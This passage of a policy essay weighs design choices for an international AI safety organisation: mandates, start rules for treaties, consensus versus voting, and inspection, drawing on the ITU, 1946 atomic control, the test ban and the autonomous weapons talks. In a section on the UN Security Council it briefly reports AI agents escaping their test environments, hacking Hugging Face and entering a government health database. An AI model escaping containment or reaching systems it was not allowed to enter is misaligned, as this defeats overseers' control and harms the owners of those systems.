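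The United States then tried to use a resolution to shrink the ITU's mandate. It proposed that the plenipotentiary conference, the meeting of all members that sets the ITU's direction every four years, prohibit work in support of AI governance, regulation and ethics. According to CircleID, it also wanted to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in the 2022 resolution and delete references to shared concerns. Five other proposals, including one from China, India and Vietnam, asked for modest changes. *Why the Next UN Tech Election Matters*, from the Washington policy institute CEPA, had warned that "a vote of one does not win at the ITU" and that reflexive objections to certain phrases would leave the United States out of the conversation.

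The conference met in Doha from November 9 to 27, 2026. *Governments strengthen global cooperation on digital technologies* (Gibson, 2026) reports that members agreed to promote secure and interoperable use of AI, support international standards and good practice for communications networks, and help developing countries build skills. The published priorities do not include testing frontier models or regulating their developers. Members did not split as they had in Dubai. CircleID's *ITU Sets Four-Year Priorities for Network Resilience, Connectivity and AI Standards* counts 179 of the 194 member states in attendance and 158 signatures on the conference's Final Acts. The ITU has restricted the provisional text to authorized users, so the public cannot yet check whether any of the American prohibition survived. The ITU's announcement also does not explain how members settled their disputes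 over the internet, including proposals to reopen the telecommunication regulations, which the Internet Society had opposed because it feared a repeat of the Dubai split.

Even a purely technical mandate can have political effects. *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI*, published by Tech Policy Press, reports that a state-backed Chinese academy leads the ITU's push on AI evaluation. It argues that China has understood how much governance happens in standards bodies when treaties are out of reach. A country that keeps the word "governance" out of a resolution but sends few experts to the standards meetings may leave other countries to write the tests for AI systems.

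### Testing a draft mandate

Before a designer asks governments to support a draft mandate, the draft should identify the gap the new body would fill, list everyone already working on it, and state what the body may not do. The ITU's bids for a role in the internet did badly on all three. "Internet governance" was too broad to identify a gap, and the proposal to distribute addresses duplicated the registries' work. The limits on the ITU's role came late, in a sentence that opponents did not believe.

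A mandate for "AI governance" would have the same weakness. The mandate could instead address a specific gap, such as a government's inability to find out about a serious accident with a model developed abroad. The drafters would then have to list the companies, national regulators and international organizations that already collect reports of such accidents, and explain what the new body would receive that they do not. The drafters might also bar the body from licensing models, judging lawful speech or passing trade secrets to other members. They could give outsiders a way to enforce those limits, as ICANN's bylaws do.

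Each step has a drawback. Respect for existing institutions can protect an unfair arrangement, as it protected the American role in ICANN for eighteen years, so the list of incumbents should include their flaws. Strict limits also exclude tasks that governments may later need, which is a serious problem in a field that changes as fast as AI. And a narrow mandate leaves negotiators fewer concessions to offer each other. They are often tempted to add subjects to win support, as they did in the biological weapons talks, which covered trade and technical cooperation as well as inspections. An AI body would do better to meet new needs by adding each task through a separate decision, with its own list of limits, so that a government can refuse the addition without leaving the organization.

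## Deciding which states must join: atomic control in 1946 and the nuclear test ban

After 55 delegations declined to sign the ITU's new regulations in Dubai, the organization went on coordinating radio frequencies as before. A body meant to restrain a dangerous technology is less able to work without key states. If the leading producer stays outside, the members restrain only themselves, and they may decide not to start at all. The American plan for atomic control in 1946 needed the Soviet Union to join, and it never did. The drafters of the 1996 test ban tried to secure every state that mattered by listing 44 that must ratify the treaty before it takes effect. Nine of those ratifications are still missing.

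### An authority that would own the atom

In January 1946 the UN General Assembly used its first resolution to create an Atomic Energy Commission, made up of the eleven members of the Security Council plus Canada. The United States, the only country with atomic bombs, needed a proposal for the commission, so Secretary of State James Byrnes asked a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson, to draft one. The committee recruited five consultants, chaired by David Lilienthal, who ran a large public power company. The physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, another of the consultants, supplied many of the ideas. The Acheson-Lilienthal report was ready in March.

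The consultants thought that inspections would fail to stop countries from making bombs if every country could develop atomic energy. A plant that makes reactor fuel can also make bomb material, so an inspector who found one would learn little about what its owner intended. Inspectors would also need to know as much as the engineers they were checking, and the consultants doubted that good engineers would take a job policing other people's work.

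The Acheson-Lilienthal Report proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would own or lease the world's uranium and thorium mines and would build and run the enrichment plants and large reactors. Governments could keep less dangerous facilities, such as small research reactors, under license. This would make inspection much simpler. Inspectors would not have to prove what a government meant to do with an enrichment plant, because merely having one would be a violation. The Authority would also spread its plants among many countries. A government that seized the plants on its own soil would gain no decisive lead, and the seizure would warn everyone else before the first new bomb was ready.

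The scheme could fail if even one large industrial country with its own uranium stayed out, because that country could build bombs while the members had given up the means to respond.

### Baruch's terms

President Harry Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier, to present the plan. Baruch kept most of it but thought its enforcement was too weak. The version he presented to the UN commission on June 14, 1946, added guaranteed punishment for violators and a rule that no country could use its Security Council veto to escape punishment.

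Acheson and Lilienthal had argued against both additions. They thought that if a great power built bombs in secret, the others would have to decide whether to go to war, and a clause on voting would not change that. In the meantime, the clause would look to Moscow like an attempt to turn the UN into an alliance against it. Moscow had some grounds for this view, since most members of the Security Council usually sided with Washington and the veto was the Soviet Union's only protection there.

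Baruch also left the timetable vague, and the timetable was probably the harder problem. The system would take effect in stages. Other countries would accept the Authority and let it survey their uranium. The United States would give up its bombs only once the controls were working, and could keep making them until then. It tested two at Bikini Atoll in July, while the commission was meeting.

### The Soviet answer

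Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, replied on June 19 with the same steps in the opposite order. States would first sign a convention banning atomic weapons, and any that had bombs would destroy them within three months after it took effect. Each government would punish violations under its own laws. The commission could work out international controls afterward.

Each side proposed that the other take the first large risk. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would show foreigners its mines and factories, and could never make them secret again, while the United States still had its bombs. Under Gromyko's, the United States would destroy its bombs in return for a promise that nobody could check. The risks were not quite equal, since the Americans would still know how to build more bombs.

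The Soviet position did move. In December 1946 Foreign Minister Vyacheslav Molotov accepted that inspectors could do their daily work without a veto, although the Security Council would still decide on punishment. In June 1947 Gromyko offered regular inspection of declared plants, which governments would continue to own. The Americans and their allies considered this offer worthless, for the reasons the consultants had given.

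Baruch got the commission to vote before these differences had narrowed. On December 30, 1946, it approved a report that followed his plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The vote achieved nothing, because the Soviet Union was the one country whose agreement the Authority needed. Five days before the vote, Soviet scientists in Moscow had started their first reactor. The commission reported in 1948 that it had reached an impasse, and the Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949.

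### Bad terms, or no acceptable terms

One explanation for the failure is that Baruch spoiled a workable plan by adding the veto clause, which was easy for Gromyko to object to and let him present the whole scheme as an attack on Soviet rights. Any explanation that blames the plan's terms also has to include the order of its steps, which left the American monopoly in place for an unspecified number of years.

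The other explanation is that no terms would have satisfied both governments. In August 1945, months before Acheson's committee existed, Joseph Stalin had ordered a crash program to build a bomb. The Soviet Union also objected to the Authority's ownership of mines and plants, which was in the original report, so dropping the veto clause would not have removed its larger objection. The American offer was also losing value. Soviet spies had got through the security of the wartime bomb project, as Hatz notes, citing work by the philosopher Toby Ord, so Moscow already had some of the knowledge that the plan would have released in stages.

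The United States might not have followed through on international atomic control either. In August 1946 Truman signed a law that sharply restricted the sharing of atomic information, even with Britain, which had helped to build the bomb. A treaty would also have needed a two-thirds vote in the Senate.

The second explanation fits the record better. Each government would have accepted some agreement, but the Soviet Union insisted on national ownership and the United States insisted on ending it. Better drafting could have resolved the veto dispute and perhaps divided the stages into smaller, matched steps, but it could not have produced a compromise on ownership. IAEA inspectors now work much as Gromyko suggested in 1947, visiting declared plants owned by governments or their companies, but that system arrived only after both superpowers had their own bombs, and it largely exempts the nuclear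 powers.

Among the studies Hatz reviews, Boudreaux and colleagues draw a similar contrast with the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which limits the spread of nuclear weapons. They argue that the treaty became possible only once the two superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both gained from stopping other countries from getting the bomb. They doubt that the leading AI powers will make a comparable deal until they share some idea of what stability in AI would look like. Zaidi and Dafoe find the same history more encouraging, arguing that the shock of the bomb led to a short period, roughly 1944 to 1951, when serious people discussed giving up national control of a weapon. They are right, but the period produced no agreement, and anyone designing an AI safety organization who counts on a similar shock should have a draft agreement ready that the rival government has already seen.

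### The 44 states of the test ban

Negotiators of the nuclear test ban faced a similar question fifty years later. The five declared nuclear powers did not want to stop testing while India, Pakistan and Israel remained free to test. Britain, China and Russia pressed hardest for a guarantee against this. The list of 44 required states therefore covers every state that took part in the 1996 negotiations and had a nuclear power or research reactor.

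India had said in June 1996 that it would not sign, partly because the nuclear powers would not commit to disarming by a fixed date. It regarded the list as an attempt to force it to join, and it blocked consensus in Geneva in August. The General Assembly then adopted the text with the list unchanged. India and Pakistan both tested nuclear bombs in May 1998.

A requirement like this gives every state on the list a veto, and as the number of holdouts grows, each has less reason to change its mind. If the United States ratified tomorrow, the treaty would still need eight more states to enter into force. Pakistan will not join before India, and China has long seemed to be waiting for the United States. The number of ratifications can also fall, as it did in November 2023 when Russia withdrew its 2000 ratification, saying it was matching the American position.

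| Position in 2026 | Listed states |
|---|---|
| Ratified | 35 |
| Signed but not ratified | China, Egypt, Iran, Israel, Russia (ratification withdrawn), United States |
| Not signed | India, North Korea, Pakistan |

The treaty has broad support, with 179 ratifications, but its drafters gave those states no way to bring it into force without every state on the required list. If the treaty was not in force after three years, the states that had ratified could hold a conference on how to speed up the process, and they have held one about every two years since 1999. The conference cannot remove a state from the list.

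### A monitoring network without a treaty in force

In November 1996 the signatories set up a preparatory commission that was supposed to be temporary, but it has spent three decades building and running the monitoring system.

Seismic stations pick up shocks in the ground, hydrophones listen in the oceans, infrasound sensors detect very low sounds in the air, and other stations sample the air for radioactive particles and gases. They send their data to Vienna, where analysts pass it on to governments. North Korea's first test, in October 2006, was small, and the network was only partly built, but more than 20 seismic stations recorded it. About two weeks later, a station at Yellowknife in northern Canada picked up traces of radioactive xenon consistent with the explosion.

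The United States, Russia and China signed the test ban treaty, joined its commission, host stations and contribute money. The commission started without their ratification, but an organization can do without ratification much more easily than without participation. The commission's example therefore doesn't show that an AI organization could start without the great powers. Its network can also detect a test by a country that never signed, as it did with North Korea, because shock waves cross borders. Satellites can photograph a large data center, but no comparable signal reveals to outsiders what someone is training inside it.

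Besides lacking inspections, the arrangement has no governing council that can formally decide that a state has broken the treaty. The signatories fund the commission, and the two largest contributors, the United States and China, each owe roughly a fifth of its budget but have never ratified the treaty. A body in this position depends on the goodwill of governments that have not bound themselves to its treaty, as the funding problems that threatened the commission's monitoring in August 2026 showed.

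### Where the United States and China stand

The two states whose absence would clearly matter most for AI both spoke at the UN Security Council on September 23, 2026, at its first meeting specifically about the safety of increasingly capable AI systems. France called the meeting after a series of incidents that summer. According to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), the UN's scientific panel had just described how AI agents built by OpenAI escaped their test environments in July and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. On the day of the meeting, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government database of health statistics.

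Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Council that international dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". He had taken the same position a year earlier, when he said "we totally reject" attempts by international bodies to assert centralized control of AI, according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*. China responded by calling for shared global governance, according to The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026). A few days later, its foreign ministry repeated that the UN should have the central role and said China was also willing to keep talking to Washington, according to Xinhua's *米国とＡＩ政府間対話などで意思疎通維持へ 中国外交部* (2026).

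China sounds like the easier member to recruit, but no one has really tested this. While the United States refuses, no one will present China with a draft agreement that includes inspectors, so China gives up very little by supporting a UN role. China is also founding its own AI organization.

The two governments agreed to much less that month. Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that on September 24 President Trump said of AI that he wanted to "leave it exactly where it is", and that China felt the same. By September 26 both governments had announced a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, and a channel for telling each other about AI incidents. They also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries, according to Fortune's *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).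 ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two official texts on AI, which match closely, except that the American one uses "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for the technology.

The next round of the dialogue was due in November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on November 10 that he expected the two sides to compare methods for testing advanced models before release, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Chinese expectations were more detailed. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary by 玉渊谭天, an account linked to Chinese state television, called for the talks to define a "major risk" and a serious loss of control, and to settle which incidents each side must report, how fast, and what happens to a government that fails to report them. As of November 17, public statements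 had addressed none of these points. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that they also had not identified who would staff the channel.

Trump and Xi Jinping then met in Shenzhen on November 19. According to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), Trump told NBC they agreed that "at least minimum guardrails" would be good but had not discussed what "minimum" meant. The same day, he said he would not allow strong regulation that held the technology back. The only specific result came from Bessent, who said both leaders agreed that no major military operation should go ahead without human involvement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Both governments can support that principle without disclosing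 anything to each other.

It is unclear whether officials held the separate November dialogue. On November 24, Gilad Abiri's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (Caixin, 2026) still described it as set for that month. The article suggests that the two sides next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system. The leaders have another chance to give the talks some substance in mid-December, when they are due to meet at the G20 summit in Miami.

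A treaty that required American ratification would therefore have no chance of entering into force at present. A system for sharing reports of AI incidents has better odds, since the United States and China have accepted the idea between themselves. *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that Friederike Schüür of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, thinks the UN could realistically monitor incidents. Xinhua reported that the AI scientist Yoshua Bengio asked the Security Council for a common definition of incidents and a shared reporting mechanism, and that OpenAI's Sam Altman also wanted fast reporting systems. Smaller states could start such a system among themselves. They would miss accidents that an American or Chinese company kept secret, but would still learn about those that affected participating states.

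### Three ways to start an AI treaty

A start rule is the clause that determines when a treaty enters into force. Drafters can require ratification by specific named states, by a minimum number of states, or by states that together account for some share of the dangerous activity.

In a hypothetical world, country A has 55 percent of the computing power used for frontier AI, B has 20, C has 8, D has 7 and E has 4. Sixty smaller states have 0.1 percent each. One draft treaty requires all five leading countries to join, another requires any 30 states, and a third requires states that together have at least 60 percent of the computing power.

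| Who ratifies | A, B, C, D and E required | Any 30 states | 60 percent of computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone except A | Not in force | In force, covers 45 percent | Not in force |
| Everyone except D | Not in force | In force, covers 93 percent | In force, covers 93 percent |
| Thirty small states | Not in force | In force, covers 3 percent | Not in force |
| A and C only | Not in force | Not in force | In force, covers 63 percent |

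The named list fails in every row, even the one where only D, with 7 percent, is absent. The test ban has the same problem on a larger scale.

A rule that a treaty takes effect after a set number of ratifications is the easiest to satisfy, but it can produce a treaty that covers almost nothing. It can also put pressure on a hesitant government. The Chemical Weapons Convention needed 65 ratifications and received the last of them in October 1996, so it was due to take effect on April 29, 1997. If the United States had missed that date, it would have had no seat on the new organization's governing council and no Americans among its inspectors. The Senate approved the treaty five days before the deadline. If the treaty had instead required ratification by a list of named states that included the United States, it could not have taken effect without U.S. ratification, and the Senate would have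 faced no deadline.

The share rule ties the treaty's start to its likely effect, and the threshold determines which countries have a veto. A country can block the treaty alone if the other countries' shares add up to less than the threshold. At 60 percent, only A can do this, because the others have 45 percent between them. B can also block it once the threshold passes 80 percent. At 95 percent, C and D can each block it too, so the rule works almost like a list of named states that must join.

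The same arithmetic applied to the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty. It could take effect only after 55 states had ratified it, including industrialized countries with 55 percent of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. When the United States, with about 36 percent, pulled out in 2001, the protocol could not take effect without Russia, which had about 17 percent. Russia did not ratify until November 2004, and in the meantime it won the European Union's support for its entry into the World Trade Organization. The ozone treaty of 1987 also required both a minimum number of states and a minimum share.

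Shares of AI computing would be harder to agree on than shares of emissions. If companies from state A own half of the computing power in state D, the drafters have to decide whether to count that half toward A or D. Many of the figures are commercial secrets. The drafters would also have to choose a reference year, and because the field grows so fast, the shares could change considerably by the time parliaments have voted.

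Rules that combine a minimum number of ratifications with ratification by certain named states can reduce some of these problems. The IAEA's statute required 18 ratifications, including at least three from five named powers, so neither the United States nor the Soviet Union could block it alone. The Non-Proliferation Treaty required ratification by the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union, plus 40 other states. It entered into force in 1970, although China and France did not join until 1992.

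The right rule depends on the mandate. An incident-reporting system could start with 30 states and grow. Limits on training would be close to useless without A and B, because A will not limit its own training while B continues, so the threshold should require both to join. In the invented world, a threshold of 85 percent would do this without letting any other country block the treaty alone.

Whatever rule the drafters choose for when the treaty takes effect, they should include a way around it in case it fails. The 1967 treaty that made Latin America a nuclear-weapon-free zone set even stricter conditions than the test ban, requiring every state in the region to ratify it and outside powers to join its protocols. But it let any state waive those conditions for itself. Most did, and by 1969 the treaty was in force among them, with a working organization. It did not take effect for Argentina,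 Brazil and Chile until 1994, or for Cuba until 2002.

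## Choosing how decisions are made: consensus, voting and moving to another forum

The rule for when a treaty takes effect matters only once negotiators have adopted a text, and in many disarmament forums any one state can block adoption. On November 21, 2026, after an all-night session in Geneva, governments gave up trying to open negotiations on a treaty about autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a further human decision. Most of the governments had wanted those negotiations, but they settled for a promise to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", which may or may not be legally binding.

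### How consensus works

Under consensus, the chair presents a text and asks whether any delegation objects. If none does, the text passes, so a government can let through a text it dislikes without voting for it. It can also put its own interpretation on the record. At an expert meeting in September 2026, for example, Turkey said it would join consensus on a "clear understanding" about one part of the report, according to a UN transcript.

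Under consensus, one objection stops a text, but delegations often don't need to object, because a chair who expects an objection will usually rewrite the text or withhold it. Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) describes how the 2026 review of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty ended with the text withheld. After four weeks of talks, the conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, announced there was no consensus on the eight-page draft. He said no state had blocked it, because he had never put it forward.

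The main obstacle was a sentence saying that Iran could never seek, develop or acquire nuclear weapons. The United States insisted on keeping it, while Iran rejected it and also objected that the draft no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear sites. This was the third review in a row without an agreed outcome. In 2015 the United States objected to a proposed conference on ridding the Middle East of weapons of mass destruction, and in 2022 Russia objected to references to the Ukrainian nuclear plant it was occupying. The treaty stays in force even when a review fails, so this does less damage than a failed negotiation.

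### Autonomous weapons, 2014 to 2026

The autonomous weapons talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 framework treaty with 128 parties. The parties add a protocol for each kind of weapon they restrict. The latest of the five protocols dates from 2003 (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). Løvold writes for a newsletter published by Lex International, a group that wants a treaty.

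Experts met informally in 2014, 2015 and 2016, and the parties then set up a formal Group of Governmental Experts, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. In 2019 the parties endorsed eleven non-binding guiding principles. In 2023 they asked the group for "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). An "instrument" can be a treaty or a set of voluntary guidelines, so governments could accept this mandate while disagreeing about what they were writing.

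The Dutch chair of the group revised a "rolling text" from session to session. In September 2025, 42 states called it a sufficient basis for negotiations. By August 2026 more than 70 states agreed, 66 of them parties to the convention, according to Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition that campaigns for a treaty. Most of the work left was finding wording that the remaining states would not block. Belgium warned the group in March against a "consensus spree" of deleting paragraphs, according to WILPF, a women's peace organization.

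The group agreed on its report in early September. AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) called it a first step toward talks on a possible treaty, while Løvold considered it heavily watered down and blamed the United States and Russia.

Seven states (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) then proposed 25 days of negotiation in 2027, with a draft protocol the same year. Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was due to chair the relevant committee at the November review conference, proposed a slower timetable, with a draft protocol by 2028. On October 29 a committee of the UN General Assembly voted 163 to 5, with nine abstentions, to call for negotiations. The United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against. That vote somewhat overstates support for a treaty, because the resolution also referred only to "an instrument".

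Russia's first objections in November were about procedure. It wanted to confine observers to a slot at the end of the day, and to let any party end the slot by complaining that a speaker had broken the conditions. Its target was the European Union, an observer since 1995 that had often used its speaking time to condemn the invasion of Ukraine. The United States also opposed Russia's conditions. Two smaller meetings under the convention ended without an agenda, according to *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty* (Løvold, 2026). In many other forums a majority could have settled the matter in minutes, but here Russia also blocked the review conference's agenda when the conference opened on November 16.

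When the conference turned to substantive issues, the United States proposed five years of discussion on nonbinding guidelines, according to NPR's *Killer robots* (2026). A clear majority backed Schialer's draft. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) traces what happened to the draft's wording.

| When | Wording under discussion | What it gave up |
|---|---|---|
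| Before the conference | Negotiate a protocol, with a draft by 2028 | Nothing yet |
| Thursday evening | "Consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol" | A clear commitment to a treaty |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" that would mainly "specify" and "codify" existing law | Much of the room for new rules |
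| Friday night | Negotiate "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements" | The word "protocol" |
| Saturday, 2:00 a.m. | Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions" | Any promise that part of it would bind |
| Saturday, 3:30 a.m. | "Elaborate" an instrument, by consensus | "Negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions" |

Russia reportedly objected to the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", and its head of delegation was said to have no instructions from Moscow to accept any negotiations. Diplomats told the Guardian that Russia was filibustering, while the American delegates wanted a text that everyone could accept, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026). South Korea, Japan, Turkey, Britain, France and Germany were among the other countries that preferred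 a nonbinding agreement. China and Iran supported a new protocol or said they were willing to accept one.

The parties now have until 2028. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement", according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). It is a small step forward, because the new mandate calls for an instrument rather than just the elements of one, as the 2023 mandate did. But Guterres and the president of the Red Cross had urged states to finish a binding treaty by the end of 2026, according to UNODA's *Briefing by the Chair of the CCW GGE on LAWS*.

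### The arithmetic of a single objection

Suppose 55 states are negotiating a text by consensus, and each has a 2 percent chance of objecting, independently of the others. The text passes only if no state objects, and the probability of that is 0.98^55, or about 33 percent. A text that each government is 98 percent likely to accept therefore fails about two times out of three. With 128 states, the chance of passing drops to about 8 percent.

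Allied governments tend to object together rather than independently, which improves the odds that a text will pass. If the 55 states formed eleven blocs of five, and each bloc had a 2 percent chance of objecting as one, the text would pass about 80 percent of the time (0.98^11). Bargaining also helps, because sponsors can rewrite a passage or offer a concession elsewhere. So 33 percent probably underestimates the chance that *some* text will pass. The original wording is less likely to pass, and the Geneva text did so only after its sponsors had taken out most of what they wanted.

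Other effects make consensus less likely. A state that opposes a text can stay silent while another blocks it, so a count of open objections understates the opposition. While Russia was blocking the text, the United States and the other governments that preferred a nonbinding agreement had no need to block it themselves. If Russia had given way, one of them might have had to. Bargaining can also create objections, since a state can withhold its consent to win something unrelated, as Russia tried to do over the European Union's speaking rights. And an average of 2 percent is irrelevant if one government has already decided to refuse, because the probability of consensus is then zero.

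### Voting inside the body

The Chemical Weapons Convention avoids this by letting its members vote on matters of substance if they try and fail to reach consensus. The chair first defers the decision for 24 hours, and then two thirds of the members present and voting can decide.

Members used the rule in June 2018. A joint investigation by the UN and the convention's organization had been naming those responsible for chemical attacks in Syria until Russia vetoed its renewal in the Security Council in 2017. Britain, where a nerve agent had poisoned a former Russian spy in March 2018, proposed that the organization's own staff take over the job. Members approved this by 82 votes to 24, with Russia, China, Iran and Syria opposed. The 82 were fewer than half of the convention's members, but the rule counted only votes for and against.

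In April 2020 the new team reported that the Syrian air force had carried out three chemical attacks in March 2017, and a year later members voted to suspend Syria's voting rights. Russia rejected the team as illegitimate but stayed in the convention. The states that had opposed creating the team could tolerate the decision, in part because it gave them no new duty beyond paying their share of the cost. The convention had already banned the attacks that the team was investigating.

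A similar rule might have saved the autonomous weapons mandate. If all 128 parties had voted, a two-thirds majority would have required 86 votes. The 66 parties that had declared themselves ready in August were not enough, but by most accounts the majority in November was larger. If the vote had passed, Russia would have had to choose between joining the negotiations and staying out.

A vote can also drive away governments that expected consensus. In Dubai in 2012, the United States lost a vote and immediately announced that it would not sign the telecommunication treaty. By contrast, the members of the Chemical Weapons Convention had accepted the voting rule when they joined.

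### Leaving the forum

If the rules do not allow a vote, supporters can take the issue to another forum, as they did with the nuclear test ban in 1996. Four later treaties had a similar history.

| Treaty | What had stalled | How the text passed | Major military powers outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landmine ban, 1997 | The weapons convention produced only a weak protocol in 1996 | A separate conference in Oslo, with voting allowed | United States, Russia, China, India |
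| Cluster munitions ban, 2008 | The same convention failed to agree on treaty negotiations in 2006 | A separate conference in Dublin of 107 willing states | United States, Russia, China, India |
| Arms Trade Treaty, 2013 | Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus at a UN conference | The UN General Assembly, 154 to 3 | United States (signed, never ratified), Russia, India |
| Nuclear weapons ban, 2017 | Disarmament talks had been deadlocked for years | A UN conference, 122 to 1 | All nine nuclear-armed states |

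Moving negotiations out of a consensus forum can produce a treaty quickly and with stricter rules. In October 1996, Canada invited governments to return to Ottawa and sign a landmine ban by the end of the following year, and 122 of them did. The United States joined the treaty talks in Oslo and asked for an exception for mines in Korea. The other delegations refused, and the United States withdrew its proposals and did not sign. Under the consensus rule of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, it could have blocked the text until it got the exception.

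Members of the landmine treaty have destroyed more than 50 million stockpiled mines, and legal trade in mines has almost stopped, even though the largest powers never joined. But the treaty has weakened since Russia invaded Ukraine. Finland, Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania have withdrawn, arguing that they could not give up mines while Russia kept them. Unlike the landmine treaty, the Arms Trade Treaty later gained a major power when China joined in 2020, seven years after abstaining in the vote on it.

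The nuclear ban has done the least to restrain the weapons it covers, because none of its members has any. Its supporters hope it will stigmatize nuclear weapons in the long run, and it may. But an AI treaty without the United States and China would have the same weakness, and AI may advance too quickly for states to wait decades for a stigma to develop.

Some campaigners already want to move the autonomous weapons talks to another forum. Before the November conference, Grete Herlofson, the head of the Norwegian Red Cross, called for a "parallel process" modeled on the landmine and cluster munitions treaties. Such a process would probably produce a strong text that Russia and the United States would not sign.

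### The case for consensus

Defenders of consensus argue that states with a powerful technology will not let states without it write their obligations. A majority can adopt a text but cannot make a government ratify it. On this view, consensus makes negotiators deal with a state's refusal while they can still change the text, and the Chemical Weapons Convention, with 193 members, is the best evidence that this can work. Withdrawals from the landmine treaty also support the argument, since states find it hard to keep a rule that does not bind their rivals.

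A treaty binds only the states that ratify it, which is also an argument against requiring consensus. A government that dislikes the text can stay out, so it doesn't need a veto to protect itself. The veto lets it stop other governments from making rules among themselves. Governments that object might answer that such rules affect them anyway, because allies refuse to host banned weapons and banks refuse to finance them. That is partly true of cluster munitions, and it explains why governments block treaties they don't have to join.

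A more serious weakness of consensus is that it gives the same veto to all 128 parties, including those that have no autonomous weapons. If the aim is to protect the states with the relevant capability, drafters could limit the veto to them. At the International Monetary Fund, votes depend mainly on a country's financial quota, and the biggest decisions need 85 percent of the total. The United States has about 16 percent, so it can block those decisions alone, while smaller members can block them only as a group. An AI body could require a two-thirds majority that includes the states with most of the world's frontier computing. That would give the United States a veto, and probably China too, depending on the threshold. Many governments would find this hard to accept, although decisions under consensus also depend on those two states, just less openly.

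### What an AI body could put to a vote

The Chemical Weapons Convention uses different rules for different decisions. A single negative vote defeats an amendment to its main obligations. Technical changes to its annexes, such as the lists of controlled chemicals, pass if no member objects within a set period. If a member does object, the full conference can still approve the change by a two-thirds vote. Members used this procedure in 2019 to add the Novichok nerve agents, the type used in a poisoning in Britain. Members of the ozone treaty can likewise tighten their phase-out schedules by majority vote. An AI body could use a similar procedure to update its list of required safety tests, or the amount of computing power above which developers must report a training run. Those details will go out of date quickly, and a consensus rule would let one government block updates.

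Members can also vote on the budget, although a large contributor that loses may simply pay late.

The drafters have to decide whether an inspection goes ahead unless the council blocks it, or only if the council approves it. A challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention goes ahead unless three quarters of the 41-member executive council vote to stop it within 12 hours. Under the test ban treaty, an on-site inspection would need 30 votes in favor on a council of 51. The chemical weapons rule makes it much harder for a suspected state to protect itself by lobbying, because its friends must find 31 votes against the inspection. Under the test ban treaty, they would only have to keep support below 30 votes. Governments may accept either rule if the treaty already limits what inspectors can see.

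A limit on training frontier models, a new right to enter data centers or an automatic penalty would be much harder to impose by vote, because the United States and China would probably leave, or never join, if other countries could outvote them on these questions. The drafters may have to give a veto on these decisions to the states whose conduct they most want to change, and put voting rules for everything else in the founding text. If members start with consensus on every question, they would need consensus to change that rule later, and Russia's conduct in Geneva suggests that would be hard to get.

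## Designing inspection: the biological weapons protocol

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans a whole class of weapons, but its members have never agreed on how to check compliance. Between 1995 and 2001, about 55 of them negotiated a protocol that would have sent inspectors into vaccine plants and laboratories. The United States rejected the draft on July 25, 2001, and because the talks ran by consensus, its objection was enough to stop them. It objected mainly that inspectors could find out little about weapons work by visiting a laboratory, while possibly learning a lot of unrelated information.

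### A ban without inspectors

The convention bans germs and toxins according to their purpose. Members may keep them for vaccines, protection and other peaceful work, but not for use as weapons. The ban has not gone out of date because it covers any microbe that scientists later discover or create. But defining the ban by purpose makes inspection difficult, because the same tank can grow bacteria for a vaccine or a bomb, depending on what its owner intends.

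The negotiators of the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention did not give anyone the job of checking compliance. A government that suspects another can ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council, where the accused may have a veto. UNIDIR (2023), the UN's disarmament research institute, points out that in practice each member has relied on its own resources to judge the others. In 2022, Russia complained to the Council about American-supported laboratories in Ukraine, and only China joined it in voting for an investigation.

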